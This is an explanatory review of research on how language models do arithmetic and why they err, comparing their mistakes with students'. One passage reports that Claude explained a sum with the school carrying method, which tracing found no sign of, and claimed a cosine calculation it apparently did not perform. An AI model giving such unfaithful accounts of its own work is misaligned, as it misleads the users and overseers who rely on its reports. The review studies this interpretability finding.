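These accounts mostly fit together. The helix describes how a network stores numbers, and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be active when the angle on the circle with period 10 is close to 180 degrees. One that responds to a range of results could depend on the angle on the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same four periods in the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and when they replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance. On this account, Claude's two paths are groups of such neurons, with the coarse ones giving the size of the answer and the fine ones its last digit.

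Researchers disagree about whether all this amounts to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it does, but Nikankin and colleagues think the models use neither an algorithm nor pure memory. An algorithm for adding should keep working as the numbers grow. The evidence for rotation comes from numbers below 100, and GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently, with a sharp break at 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues', where the numbers went up to 300. Its method seems to work only over a narrow range, but the prompts also differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction to output only a number because prompting with the sum alone had given much worse results.

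Llama's stored numbers fit the helix well, but the helix for the answer influenced the output less than it did in GPT-J, so Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably adds in other ways as well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives the rotation account some support in Llama-3.1-8B. It describes 28 neurons in layer 18 that use Fourier features to compute the sum of two numbers, and finds that the model uses the same addition machinery for questions about things that repeat in a cycle. However, the researchers had to amplify their intervention on these features tenfold to change the model's answers, and they take this as a sign that later layers also affect the answers.

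*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like number codes in many open models, though not in OLMo 2 32B. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the codes of different model families are nearly interchangeable. Both papers linked these codes to mistakes. Numbers whose stored form strays from the regular waves account for some of the arithmetic errors, and moving them closer to the pattern made the models more accurate. This cause of error has no obvious counterpart in pupils, who may misread a 7 but don't have a permanently imprecise idea of a number such as 67.

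All of this applies to models that read a whole number as one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit may work differently, since they receive the digits separately, as the school method requires.

### How the model explains itself

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers had found no sign of it when they traced the model's computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of producing the answers.

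One sum is limited evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it might have missed a carry. Still, the example is a good reason for caution with the explanations in Opper's poll. The steps a model writes before its answer can match what it computes. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the tracing showed that it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the tracing found no evidence of.

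People describe their own arithmetic more accurately than models do, though still not reliably. In 1987, the psychologist Robert Siegler compared children's reports of how they added with their response times. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, they took longer the more they had to count, as expected if the reports were true. The pattern was much weaker when they reported another method, so the reports contained information about what the children had done.

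Other experiments found that people sometimes misreport how they calculate. In 1998, Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have added and subtracted, but said that they had. They described the shortcut only later. In 2001, Kirk and Ashcraft found that adults' reports are also open to suggestion. The share of simple sums that adults said they had answered from memory depended on how the instructions described the possible methods.

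Siegler and Stern's second-graders are the closest human parallel to Claude, because they too described the standard method after using a quicker one. But the children had used the standard method until shortly before, and they soon noticed that they had switched. Claude's explanation may never have described how it adds in a single pass.

### Wrong products with the right parity

Multiplication has more steps that can go wrong. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit times one-digit to three-digit times four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models had to answer immediately.

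In Qwen3.5-2B, the model with the clearest pattern, wrong digits near the end of the answer usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. For example, if the model got the tens digit wrong in 47 × 86 = 4042, it was much more likely to write 4022 or 4082 than 4032 or 4052. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the right parity. A random wrong digit would have it 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

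| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

At the other end of long answers, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one (64% in the ten-thousands place and 85% in the hundred-thousands place). An error of one always changes the parity, so the pattern from the tens place could not have appeared there. The answers were usually close to correct, with an average error of 1.1%.

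Bolton and colleagues expected the carrying errors to follow the account of Wen and colleagues, in which a model estimates each carry with some noise and then rounds it. For products of two-digit numbers, the best version of that account fitted worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. The carries in a product are much larger, up to 17 in 99 × 99, and the model may already have made a mistake in the smaller products it adds up.

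The parity of a product's tens digit is not easy to get right by accident. The last digit follows a simple rule, since it is odd only if both numbers are odd. But the tens digit of 47 × 86 depends on 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42, which add up to 84, so the digit is 4. A model that gets its parity right has used most of this information.

But 44.4% may be too low a baseline, since it assumes that wrong digits are random. If a model left out one of the two cross products, such as 4 × 6, it would often preserve the tens digit's parity, because products of two digits are mostly even. For two-digit numbers, this happens in 66% of the cases where the tens digit changes. That rate is well below 92.7% but close to the figures for the other two Qwen models, which might therefore be making ordinary omissions.

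Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks parity more robustly than the exact digit, which would fit a code with a separate component of period 2, but they haven't looked inside the model to check. It is unclear why the effect is missing in Gemma, which also reads one digit at a time. Gemma may have been too inaccurate for any pattern to show. However, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity.

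### Why networks struggle to learn long multiplication

A network built to study multiplication has the kind of code that Bolton and colleagues mean. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained tiny two-layer networks to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, accuracy stayed below 1%, and a 12-layer network did no better. A two-layer network reached 100% when its training data at first included the written working, which the researchers then removed bit by bit until only the question and answer remained.

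The ordinary network learned the digits at both ends of the answer and never learned the four in the middle. If a₀ is the last digit of one number, a₁ the one before it, and so on, and b does the same for the other number, then the digit k places from the end of the answer is

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,

where sₖ is the sum of all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the place before. The last digit needs one product. The digit three places further left needs four of its own, plus a carry that depends on six others. Bai and colleagues found that the network got stuck on a partial solution that ignored many of these connections.

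In the successful network, attention heads in the first layer each picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product, and heads in the second layer collected the pairs they needed. A network of the same size failed with ordinary training, so the obstacle was mainly finding this solution rather than the network's size. When the researchers instead trained the network to also predict the running total sₖ + rₖ₋₁, it learned to multiply without seeing written working.

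*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way the numbers are laid out. In a single line of text, digits that must be combined can be far apart. On a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that a network with 321 parameters is then enough to multiply. Pupils have the same advantage when they write the numbers in columns.

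The successful network stored the ten digits at the corners of a prism with two pentagonal faces, one for the even digits and one for the odd. The largest difference in the arrangement was between the two faces, so a little noise is more likely to turn a digit into another of the same parity than into one of the opposite parity. Something similar may happen in Qwen3.5-2B, although that model learned from ordinary text. This is easy to test on the existing data. Neighbouring corners of each pentagon differ by 4 or 6, so a prism would make 4002 and 4082 more common wrong answers to 47 × 86 (which is 4042) than 4022 and 4062.

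### Times tables and parity in people

People's wrong products follow a different pattern. Since the 1980s, Jamie Campbell and other psychologists have found that when adults get a single-digit product wrong, they usually give another number from the times table, often from the same row. They might say 7 × 8 is 48, which is 6 × 8. The usual explanation is that people recall products from memory, and similar problems such as 6 × 8 interfere with recalling the answer to 7 × 8.

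Slips like this would not produce Qwen3.5-2B's errors. Moving to the next entry in a row changes the product by one of its factors, so the product stays odd or even only if that factor is even. Only four of the nine digits from 1 to 9 are even, so this would happen no more often than chance. The five models might make human-like slips on the times table itself, but Bolton and colleagues' set contains only 81 such products, and they don't report which wrong answers the models gave for those products.

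Parity affects how people judge a proposed answer. Lester Krueger showed in 1986 that adults reject a wrong product faster if its parity is also wrong, as in 2 × 2 = 5. He concluded that they check the answer against the odd-even rule. In 2000, Aliette Lochy and colleagues suggested that an odd answer may just look unfamiliar, because three-quarters of all products are even. People were slow to reject an even answer to a product of two odd numbers, such as 3 × 7 = 22, which they should reject quickly if they applied the rule.

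Qwen3.5-2B's last digits had the right parity in 89.8% of errors, but the model wrote even digits so often that this habit alone would have produced 79.1%. Most of the effect in the last digit may therefore come from familiarity with even products, as Lochy and colleagues proposed for people. But a preference for even digits would have barely helped the model match the parity of the tens digits, because only 54% of the correct ones are even.

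## Whether models choose the same wrong exam answers as students

Researchers can compare models' mistakes with students' by giving models exam questions that students have already answered and seeing which wrong options each chose. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters this way, using 3,202 multiple-choice questions from three assessment platforms. There were 946 questions on biology, 807 on mathematics, 636 on physics, 285 on reading comprehension, 268 on the humanities and 260 on social sciences. Every question had four options and had been answered by at least 50 students, more than 5% of whom got it wrong. On average, 60.5% of students answered correctly.

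### Two ways of scoring an option

The researchers used each model's probabilities to determine its choice in two ways. In the letter method, they gave the model the question with all four options and took the letter (A to D) with the highest probability as its choice. In the text method, they gave the model only the question, without the options to compare, and calculated how likely it was to continue with the words of each option. They averaged over tokens so that long answers had no disadvantage.

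Students tended to favour the wrong options to which the models assigned higher probabilities. For five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 with the letter method and between 0.13 and 0.18 with the text method, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The calculation left out the correct options, so a model's ability to pick the right answers couldn't raise the correlation.

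The researchers then looked only at the questions each model got wrong. They gave each wrong choice an alignment score, which is the share of students who chose the same option divided by the share who chose the most popular wrong option. Suppose B was the most popular wrong option, chosen by 30% of students, and 20% chose C, which was also wrong. A model that chose B would score 1, and a model that chose C would score 20/30, or 0.67.

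The table shows how often seven of the ten models, when wrong, chose the distractor that students chose most often. A model choosing at random among the three distractors would pick it 33% of the time.

| Model | Errors, letter method | Commonest distractor chosen | Errors, text method | Commonest distractor chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 2,079 | 38.7% |
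| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 1,630 | 41.3% |
| Llama 8B | 1,259 | 51.4% | 1,684 | 43.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 561 | 58.6% | 1,451 | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 1,352 | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |

With the letter method, the match between models' and students' wrong answers is far above chance. It is much weaker with the text method, but that method may not be a fair test. Qwen 72B got three times as many questions wrong when it couldn't see the options, perhaps because a question like "Which of these is a mammal?" hardly makes sense without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter method gives a closer match because students also compare the options side by side.

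### How close the match is

The average alignment scores, 0.73 to 0.80 with the letter method, are inflated because even a random choice earns partial credit. Random choices would average 0.72 in the example with B, C and D, and probably about 0.61 across the real questions. The 0.61 estimate comes from the smallest Qwen model, which spread its errors almost evenly over the three distractors with the text method and still scored 0.65.

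If random choices average 0.61, the most common wrong option accounted for roughly 54% of the students' wrong answers. A model that got a question wrong was therefore about as likely to choose that option as a student who got it wrong.

That makes the models look very much like students, but they match the class as a whole less well. A model always takes its highest-scoring option, so a model that ranked the distractors as the class did would choose the most common one whenever it erred. The models chose a different distractor in 41% to 51% of their errors. Some of these mismatches must be due to noise in the student data. If 50 students answered a question and 6% of them got it wrong, only three answers determine which distractor is most common.

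Larger models generally matched students more often, but they also made fewer errors, presumably on harder questions. Comparing all the models on the same questions would show whether size itself makes a difference.

### Other reasons for choosing the same option

Liu and colleagues describe the result as alignment with students' misconceptions, but the study offers little support for that claim about arithmetic. Only a quarter of the questions are mathematical, and the study gives no results by subject. The match could be much stronger or weaker in mathematics than in biology, for example.

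The multiple-choice format also makes models more likely to match students' wrong answers. Test writers choose wrong options that they expect students to pick, and a model has to choose from the same short list. It can't give an answer that no student would think of, such as a total thousands of digits too long. Of the four tests of likeness, the one that requires the same wrong answer is therefore easier to pass here than in long addition.

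Some distractors may look right to any reader who doesn't know the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same legal question wrong, they chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

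Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on a wide range of exam questions. When two of their 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. The larger models' closer match with students might therefore be part of a general convergence on the same tempting options. But the two studies used different questions, so the 60% isn't an exact baseline for the match with students.

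Models also prefer some answer letters over others. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options and found that part of the pattern in 24 models' errors followed the letter rather than the content. Most of this came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which also had the lowest match with students in the exam study. A fixed preference for one letter would usually make a model less likely to match students, unless test writers tend to put the most tempting wrong answer under that letter.

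Finally, the models may have learned the mistakes from people. Their training text probably includes homework forums, teachers' guides to misconceptions, and perhaps some of the exam questions with students' wrong answers. In that case, a model could have acquired the errors without going through anything like a child's reasoning.

*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could identify the wrong option students choose most often in each of 236 school mathematics questions, with the correct answers marked. The models were right 35.5% to 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% by chance. When asked for the least popular wrong option, three of the four did worse than chance. If these models learned about students' mistakes from their training text, they can use little of that knowledge when asked for it directly. The test is noisy, though,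 because a question needed only ten responses and one wrong answer to be included.

### Questions the models had not seen

New questions can reduce the influence of training text. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used a physics test that had never been online, with 21 questions about relative motion. They gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2 (with reasoning off), Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students.

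GPT-5.2 chose a wrong option at least once on 11 questions, and its most common wrong option was the same as the students' on four of them. On those four, it chose that option in at most 20% of its attempts. On the six questions where it chose the same wrong option in at least 40% of its attempts, the students' most common wrong option was different. Gemini 3 Pro matched the students on two of five questions and Gemini 3 Flash on one of four.

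By contrast, Tufino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a chatbot's wrong answers often mirrored common student misconceptions. That study used the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test whose questions and answers have been online for decades. One would expect this difference if models picked up students' mistakes from text about the test.

But the new test also differed in presenting each question as an image, often with a hand-drawn diagram, and most of the models' errors came from misreading the picture. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat passes along it. GPT-5.2 misread the drone's direction in all 30 attempts, then applied the correct physics to the wrong path. About 84% of the students got this question right. A text-only test would be a better control, and it should use arithmetic questions if the aim is to compare arithmetic errors.

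Several changes to such a test could help separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause of the match | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a letter | Rotate the options | The model keeps choosing the same letter |
| Distractors that look right | Show the options without the question | The model still chooses the students' favourite distractor |
| A short list of tempting answers | Ask for the answer without options | The model's wrong answers no longer match the students' |
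| Students' mistakes in the training text | Train two otherwise identical models, one without such text | Only the model that saw the mistakes matches students |
| The same wrong rule | Use new numbers for which the rule predicts specific errors | The model gives the predicted wrong answers and is right when the rule gives the right answer |

Worden and colleagues mention the question 1/2 + 1/3, where pupils who add the numerators and denominators separately get 2/5. A model that chooses 2/5 from a list may have followed this rule or may just have picked a plausible-looking option. If it also gives 3/7 for 1/3 + 2/4 when no options are listed, and makes the corresponding error on other pairs of fractions, the rule becomes the better explanation. The model might still have learned the rule from text, and only a comparison of training data could settle where it came from.

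### Asking a model to answer as a student

The models in the exam study were trying to answer correctly, but in *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to play students. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a representative sample of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Ten open models each played a class of 300 students at four skill levels and were told to forget that they were AI models.

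These simulated classes predicted fairly well which questions pupils find hard. For the best model, Gemma-2-27B, the correlation between the simulated and real shares of correct answers reached 0.78 in grade 12. A combination of three Gemma models reached 0.82. Models that were better at mathematics were often worse at predicting difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% of the questions when answering as itself, but its simulated classes had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.56.

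The simulated classes were much worse at predicting which mistakes pupils make. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues call this modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for questions with four options and 20% for those with five. These figures are too low because they count the correct option, which can't be the most common wrong answer. Without it, chance is 33% with four options and 25% with five, so the weakest models may have done no better than guessing.

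One printed answer suggests how a model's errors can differ from a student's. A girl has saved $20 a week for three weeks towards a $240 flute, and the question asks how many more weeks she needs. The correct answer is 9. Gemma-2-9B, playing a student at the lowest skill level, multiplied 20 by 3 and got 50. It then arrived at 160 weeks, couldn't find that among the options, and picked the largest one, 12. The answer sounds like a struggling student's, but it contains several unrelated mistakes, whereas a student with a misconception would repeat the same one.

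This result is compatible with the higher match in the exam study, because a model may invent mistakes on request by a different process from the one that produces its unintentional mistakes. Unlike the exam study's questions, all of Acquaye and colleagues' were mathematical, so the gap might also mean that models resemble students less in mathematics than in other subjects. Breaking down the exam study's results by subject would test this.

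Other research suggests that models have trouble staying in the role of a student. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the "competence paradox", in which a model's own knowledge interferes with answering as someone who knows less. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), simulated students drop their assigned misconception at any sign of correction and work out the answer afresh. Real pupils hold on to their misconceptions longer, as the repeated tests in the Australian decimal study showed.

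### Training a model to make a mistake

Researchers can also change the model itself. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) describes a training method called MISTAKE that needs no examples of real students' errors. Suppose the question is to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. The model generates a wrong answer, perhaps 17, and a misconception that would explain it, such as the belief that the range is the largest number. It then answers the question again as a student with that belief would. If it gets 17 again, the misconception probably explains the wrong answer, and the example gets more weight in training.

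Ross and Andreas used such examples to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one to simulate students and one to identify misconceptions, and repeated the process four times. They tested the student version on questions for which teachers had written the distractors and labeled the misconceptions behind them. Given a description of a misconception, it chose the matching wrong answer 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8% before training. The paper reports this gain of 3.6 percentage points as an improvement of about 9%, relative to the starting score. Without such training, GPT-4.1 reached 66.3% on this task, although it could solve 92.4% of the questions.

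The training taught Llama to answer according to a misconception described in the prompt. Ross and Andreas did not test whether the trained model also made these errors when the prompt did not ask for them. It is also unclear whether the trained model could still solve the questions correctly, because the 69.4% reported for this is the original Llama's score.

In their algebra experiments, Liu and colleagues answered both questions for a narrower set of problems. Their training data came from a program, much like BUGGY, that solves 16 types of linear equation and can insert any of 20 known mistakes, such as turning 2(3x + 4) into 3x + 8. The researchers first trained three small models to solve at least 90% of the equations correctly, then trained them on a single mistake.

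Learning the mistake also made the models considerably worse at types of equation where it could not occur, though accuracy fell more slowly there than on equations where it could. Mixing in one correct example for every four mistaken ones could prevent most of this decline, and the models still made the mistake where it applied.

Training on ten mistakes at once did not have this side effect. With 100 to 800 examples of each mistake, the models learned the mistakes while their accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on several kinds of error helps a model distinguish wrong reasoning from right.

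The instructions may be a simpler explanation. Given 4x = 12, one of the ten mistakes leads to x = 12 and another to x = 16, so a model can reproduce both reliably only if the prompt indicates which one to make. A model trained on all ten therefore has to use that instruction, and can more easily keep the mistakes separate from ordinary solving. A model trained on one mistake can make the same error everywhere without using the instruction. Training on one mistake with varied instructions, some of which ask for the correct solution, would help test this explanation.

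### What trained misconceptions reveal about unprompted errors

A language model can learn a wrong rule, but that doesn't show that ordinary models follow one when they make mistakes. The algebra models were trained on hundreds or thousands of clean examples of the same error, whereas ordinary training text mixes errors with many correct solutions.

The experiments make it less likely that models learn misconceptions from training text that only states wrong answers. The algebra models hardly learned a mistake from wrong final answers alone, so a web page that only states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may not teach a model to misjudge other decimals, though a page that explains the choice by comparing 11 with 9 might. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments gave small models brief additional training, and the original training on vast amounts of text could work differently.

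A model with a known misconception would also help researchers check their methods for explaining errors. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three algebra models, is also the model whose decimal errors Transluce reduced by switching off neurons linked to Bible verses and dates. Researchers could train a copy of it to read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, then switch off the same neurons. If the trained error disappeared too, researchers could not tell from the original experiment whether the model had a whole-number misconception or was distracted by verses and dates. If the trained error remained, the original errors probably had a different cause from the misconception built into the copy.

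## Whether arithmetic shortcuts predict failures on other tasks

Researchers who study how a model adds 36 and 59 mostly want to learn about more than arithmetic. Bie and colleagues treat arithmetic as "a convenient probe" for failures of AI in general. The claim behind such work is that a model that answers simple sums from partial cues will also fail at other tasks when their cues are misleading. This could be true in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

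The boldest version of the claim is that a single component causes both failures. Llama-3.1-8B appears to use the same neurons to add numbers and to answer questions about things that repeat in a cycle, so a component can serve more than one task. To show that a shared component causes failures, researchers would have to alter it and see errors on both tasks change together while performance on unrelated tasks stayed the same. They could start with the neurons linked to Bible verses, which Transluce switched off to reduce Llama's decimal errors. If those neurons lead Llama to place 9.11 after 9.8 because they help it order verses, switching them off should also make it worse at saying which of two verses comes later.

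The two failures might instead share no component. The same kind of training may have produced a similar shortcut for each task. To support this explanation, researchers would have to predict from the training, before testing, which tasks and answers will go wrong. Better still, they could train two otherwise identical models on different text and show that the shortcuts differ as predicted.

In its most modest form, the claim is that arithmetic is only an example of how a high average score can hide predictable failures. This can be true even if the failures on different tasks have no common cause, as long as a model does well overall but keeps failing on a group of questions that someone can describe in advance. Llama-3.1-8B fits this description because it compared decimals with one place perfectly but often failed on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11.

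Some failures that look like transfer support none of these versions. If a task contains a sum, a model that gets the sum wrong will probably get the task wrong, however well it reasons. Ni calls this a "weakest link" problem. It doesn't show that the model takes shortcuts elsewhere. Ni also notes that, even among number tasks, scores on the isolated tasks of *Number Cookbook* do not reliably predict scores on NumericBench, which tests numbers embedded in passages of text.

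### Word problems with new numbers

The best-known evidence for shortcuts outside plain arithmetic comes from school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 such problems, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models tested tended to do worse on the new versions. In a separate test, adding irrelevant clauses, such as one giving the color of some pencils in a question about their price, also lowered accuracy.

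Shortcuts could explain both results. A model that has partly memorized a published question may answer incorrectly when the numbers change, and a model that uses every number in a question will include the two blue pencils in its calculation. Both shortcuts work well on ordinary school exercises. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with changed numbers on 20 of the original models, all with open weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their main objection was statistical. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 originals, and all 50 versions of a hard original tend to be hard, so they can't count as 5,000 independent results. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that gives each original its own difficulty:

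log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + uₜ + b₁V.

Here uₜ is the difficulty of original t and all its versions, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. If b₁ is negative, the model does worse on new versions. To see how much b₁ depended on the choice of questions, they refitted the regression 2,000 times on random resamples of the 100 originals.

The difference between new and original questions was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one at the 5% level, so the effect is probably real in some of them. A drop of a few percentage points is hard to detect with 100 original questions, so the other 12 models may also have been affected.

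Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers, although *GSM-Symbolic* described the range as not significantly larger. The two distributions differ by at most 12 percentage points. To measure the effect of number size, they added a term b₂γ to the regression, where γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the question. A question containing 12 and 250 has γ = 1.08 + 2.40 = 3.48. If a new version has 45 and 870 instead, γ rises to 4.59.

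With this term included, the difference between new and original questions was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In three of those four, larger numbers significantly predicted more errors. This doesn't mean that number size explains the whole drop in the four models, since a small change in b₁ can move a result across the 5% significance threshold. This measure of number size is also crude, because it counts digits but ignores carries, which matter a great deal in long addition.

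The researchers then gave the eight models four other prompts, with example solutions in a different style. Two of these asked for a Python function, which an interpreter ran. With either code prompt, larger numbers no longer predicted errors. The models' responses to the prompts suggest several different problems:

| Model | When the new versions were significantly harder | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
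| phi-2 | With all three prose prompts, but not with code | Calculating with larger numbers |
| gemma-2b | With two prose prompts, but not when it first listed the given quantities | Keeping track of which number belongs to what |
| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B | Only with the original prompt | Reliance on patterns from training |

Długosz and colleagues inferred these problems from the models' answers alone, without examining the models' internals. If they are right, phi-2's failures are weakest-link failures, and only gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B give much support to the idea that similar training produces similar shortcuts. They did not repeat the irrelevant-clause test, so their criticism does not affect that result. All the models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

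### Answers and tasks that are common in text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training and worked forwards. Because language models learn mainly by predicting text from the internet, the researchers expected a model to do better when a task, or its answer, is common in such text, even if the rare version is no harder. These are some of GPT-4's results:

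| Task | Common version | Correct | Other version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Decode a message with shifted letters | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
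| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so text often contains pairs of numbers that fit it. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so explanations of ciphers tend to use it too. Some of the gaps may have other causes, since a second letter can be hard to find inside a token, and people also find reverse alphabetical order harder. But a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the gap between those two.

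The last row is a control. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while descending order appears only 1.5 times as often as ascending order. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected a large performance gap for words and hardly any for numbers, and their results matched.

Models also err toward common answers. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% when there were 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. In one example, it answered 30 for a list of 29. A model that answered 30 for every list of about that length would score 100% on the longer list and 0% on the shorter one. The list of 30 is therefore a congruent item, and the 97% is weak evidence that GPT-4 can count.

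This is the best support for the training-based version of the claim, because the same idea correctly predicted failures on tasks as different as ciphers, sorting and arithmetic. The evidence is still correlational, because McCoy and colleagues compared existing models with existing text and did not train a model on text in which the formula with 7/5 was the common one.

An answer's frequency in text also explains only some arithmetic errors. The total of two random 75-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in any text, and neither have the wrong totals a model might give. Frequency therefore can't explain why carrying errors cluster at columns that total 9 or 10, and it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-J misses so many sums by exactly 10.

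Training a model to reason in writing made these effects smaller. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on some of the same tasks. The model formed words from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, and it sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order. But these scores were too high to leave much room for a gap. When every word in the list began with "i", which forced the model to compare later letters, it was again better at alphabetical order. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

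### Easy questions, asked again and again

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether current models get easy questions right every time. It contains 136 families of four closely related questions, about half of them on images. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people, working without a calculator, had to solve the first question in each family. At least one of several models available during the writing also had to fail each question, so the test collects known weak spots rather than sampling everyday use.

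Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This equals 1 if all six are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the family's score, so a single wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3. The table shows the average of these scores for five of the 18 models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning.

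| Model | Single answers correct | Average family score | Mathematical and symbolic families | Vision families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

Refusals count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest family score of all 18 models. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its score is higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Giving it four attempts at each question instead of one raised the share it solved by only 0.1 points, so it fails the same questions almost every time.

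This supports the modest version of the claim, that high averages hide repeated failures. It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted those failures. A pupil with a misconception should fail most of the questions in a family, but among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. In most families with any error (61% to 85%, depending on the model), the errors were all on one question. However, Kelly and colleagues did not choose the variations to separate a wrong rule from the right one. A model with the whole-number misconception would wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9 but correctly rank 9.4 above 9.03, so its errors would also look isolated in a family made up of those two questions.

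Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. That variation produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together produced 11. Something in that question must mislead many models, even if nobody has identified it.

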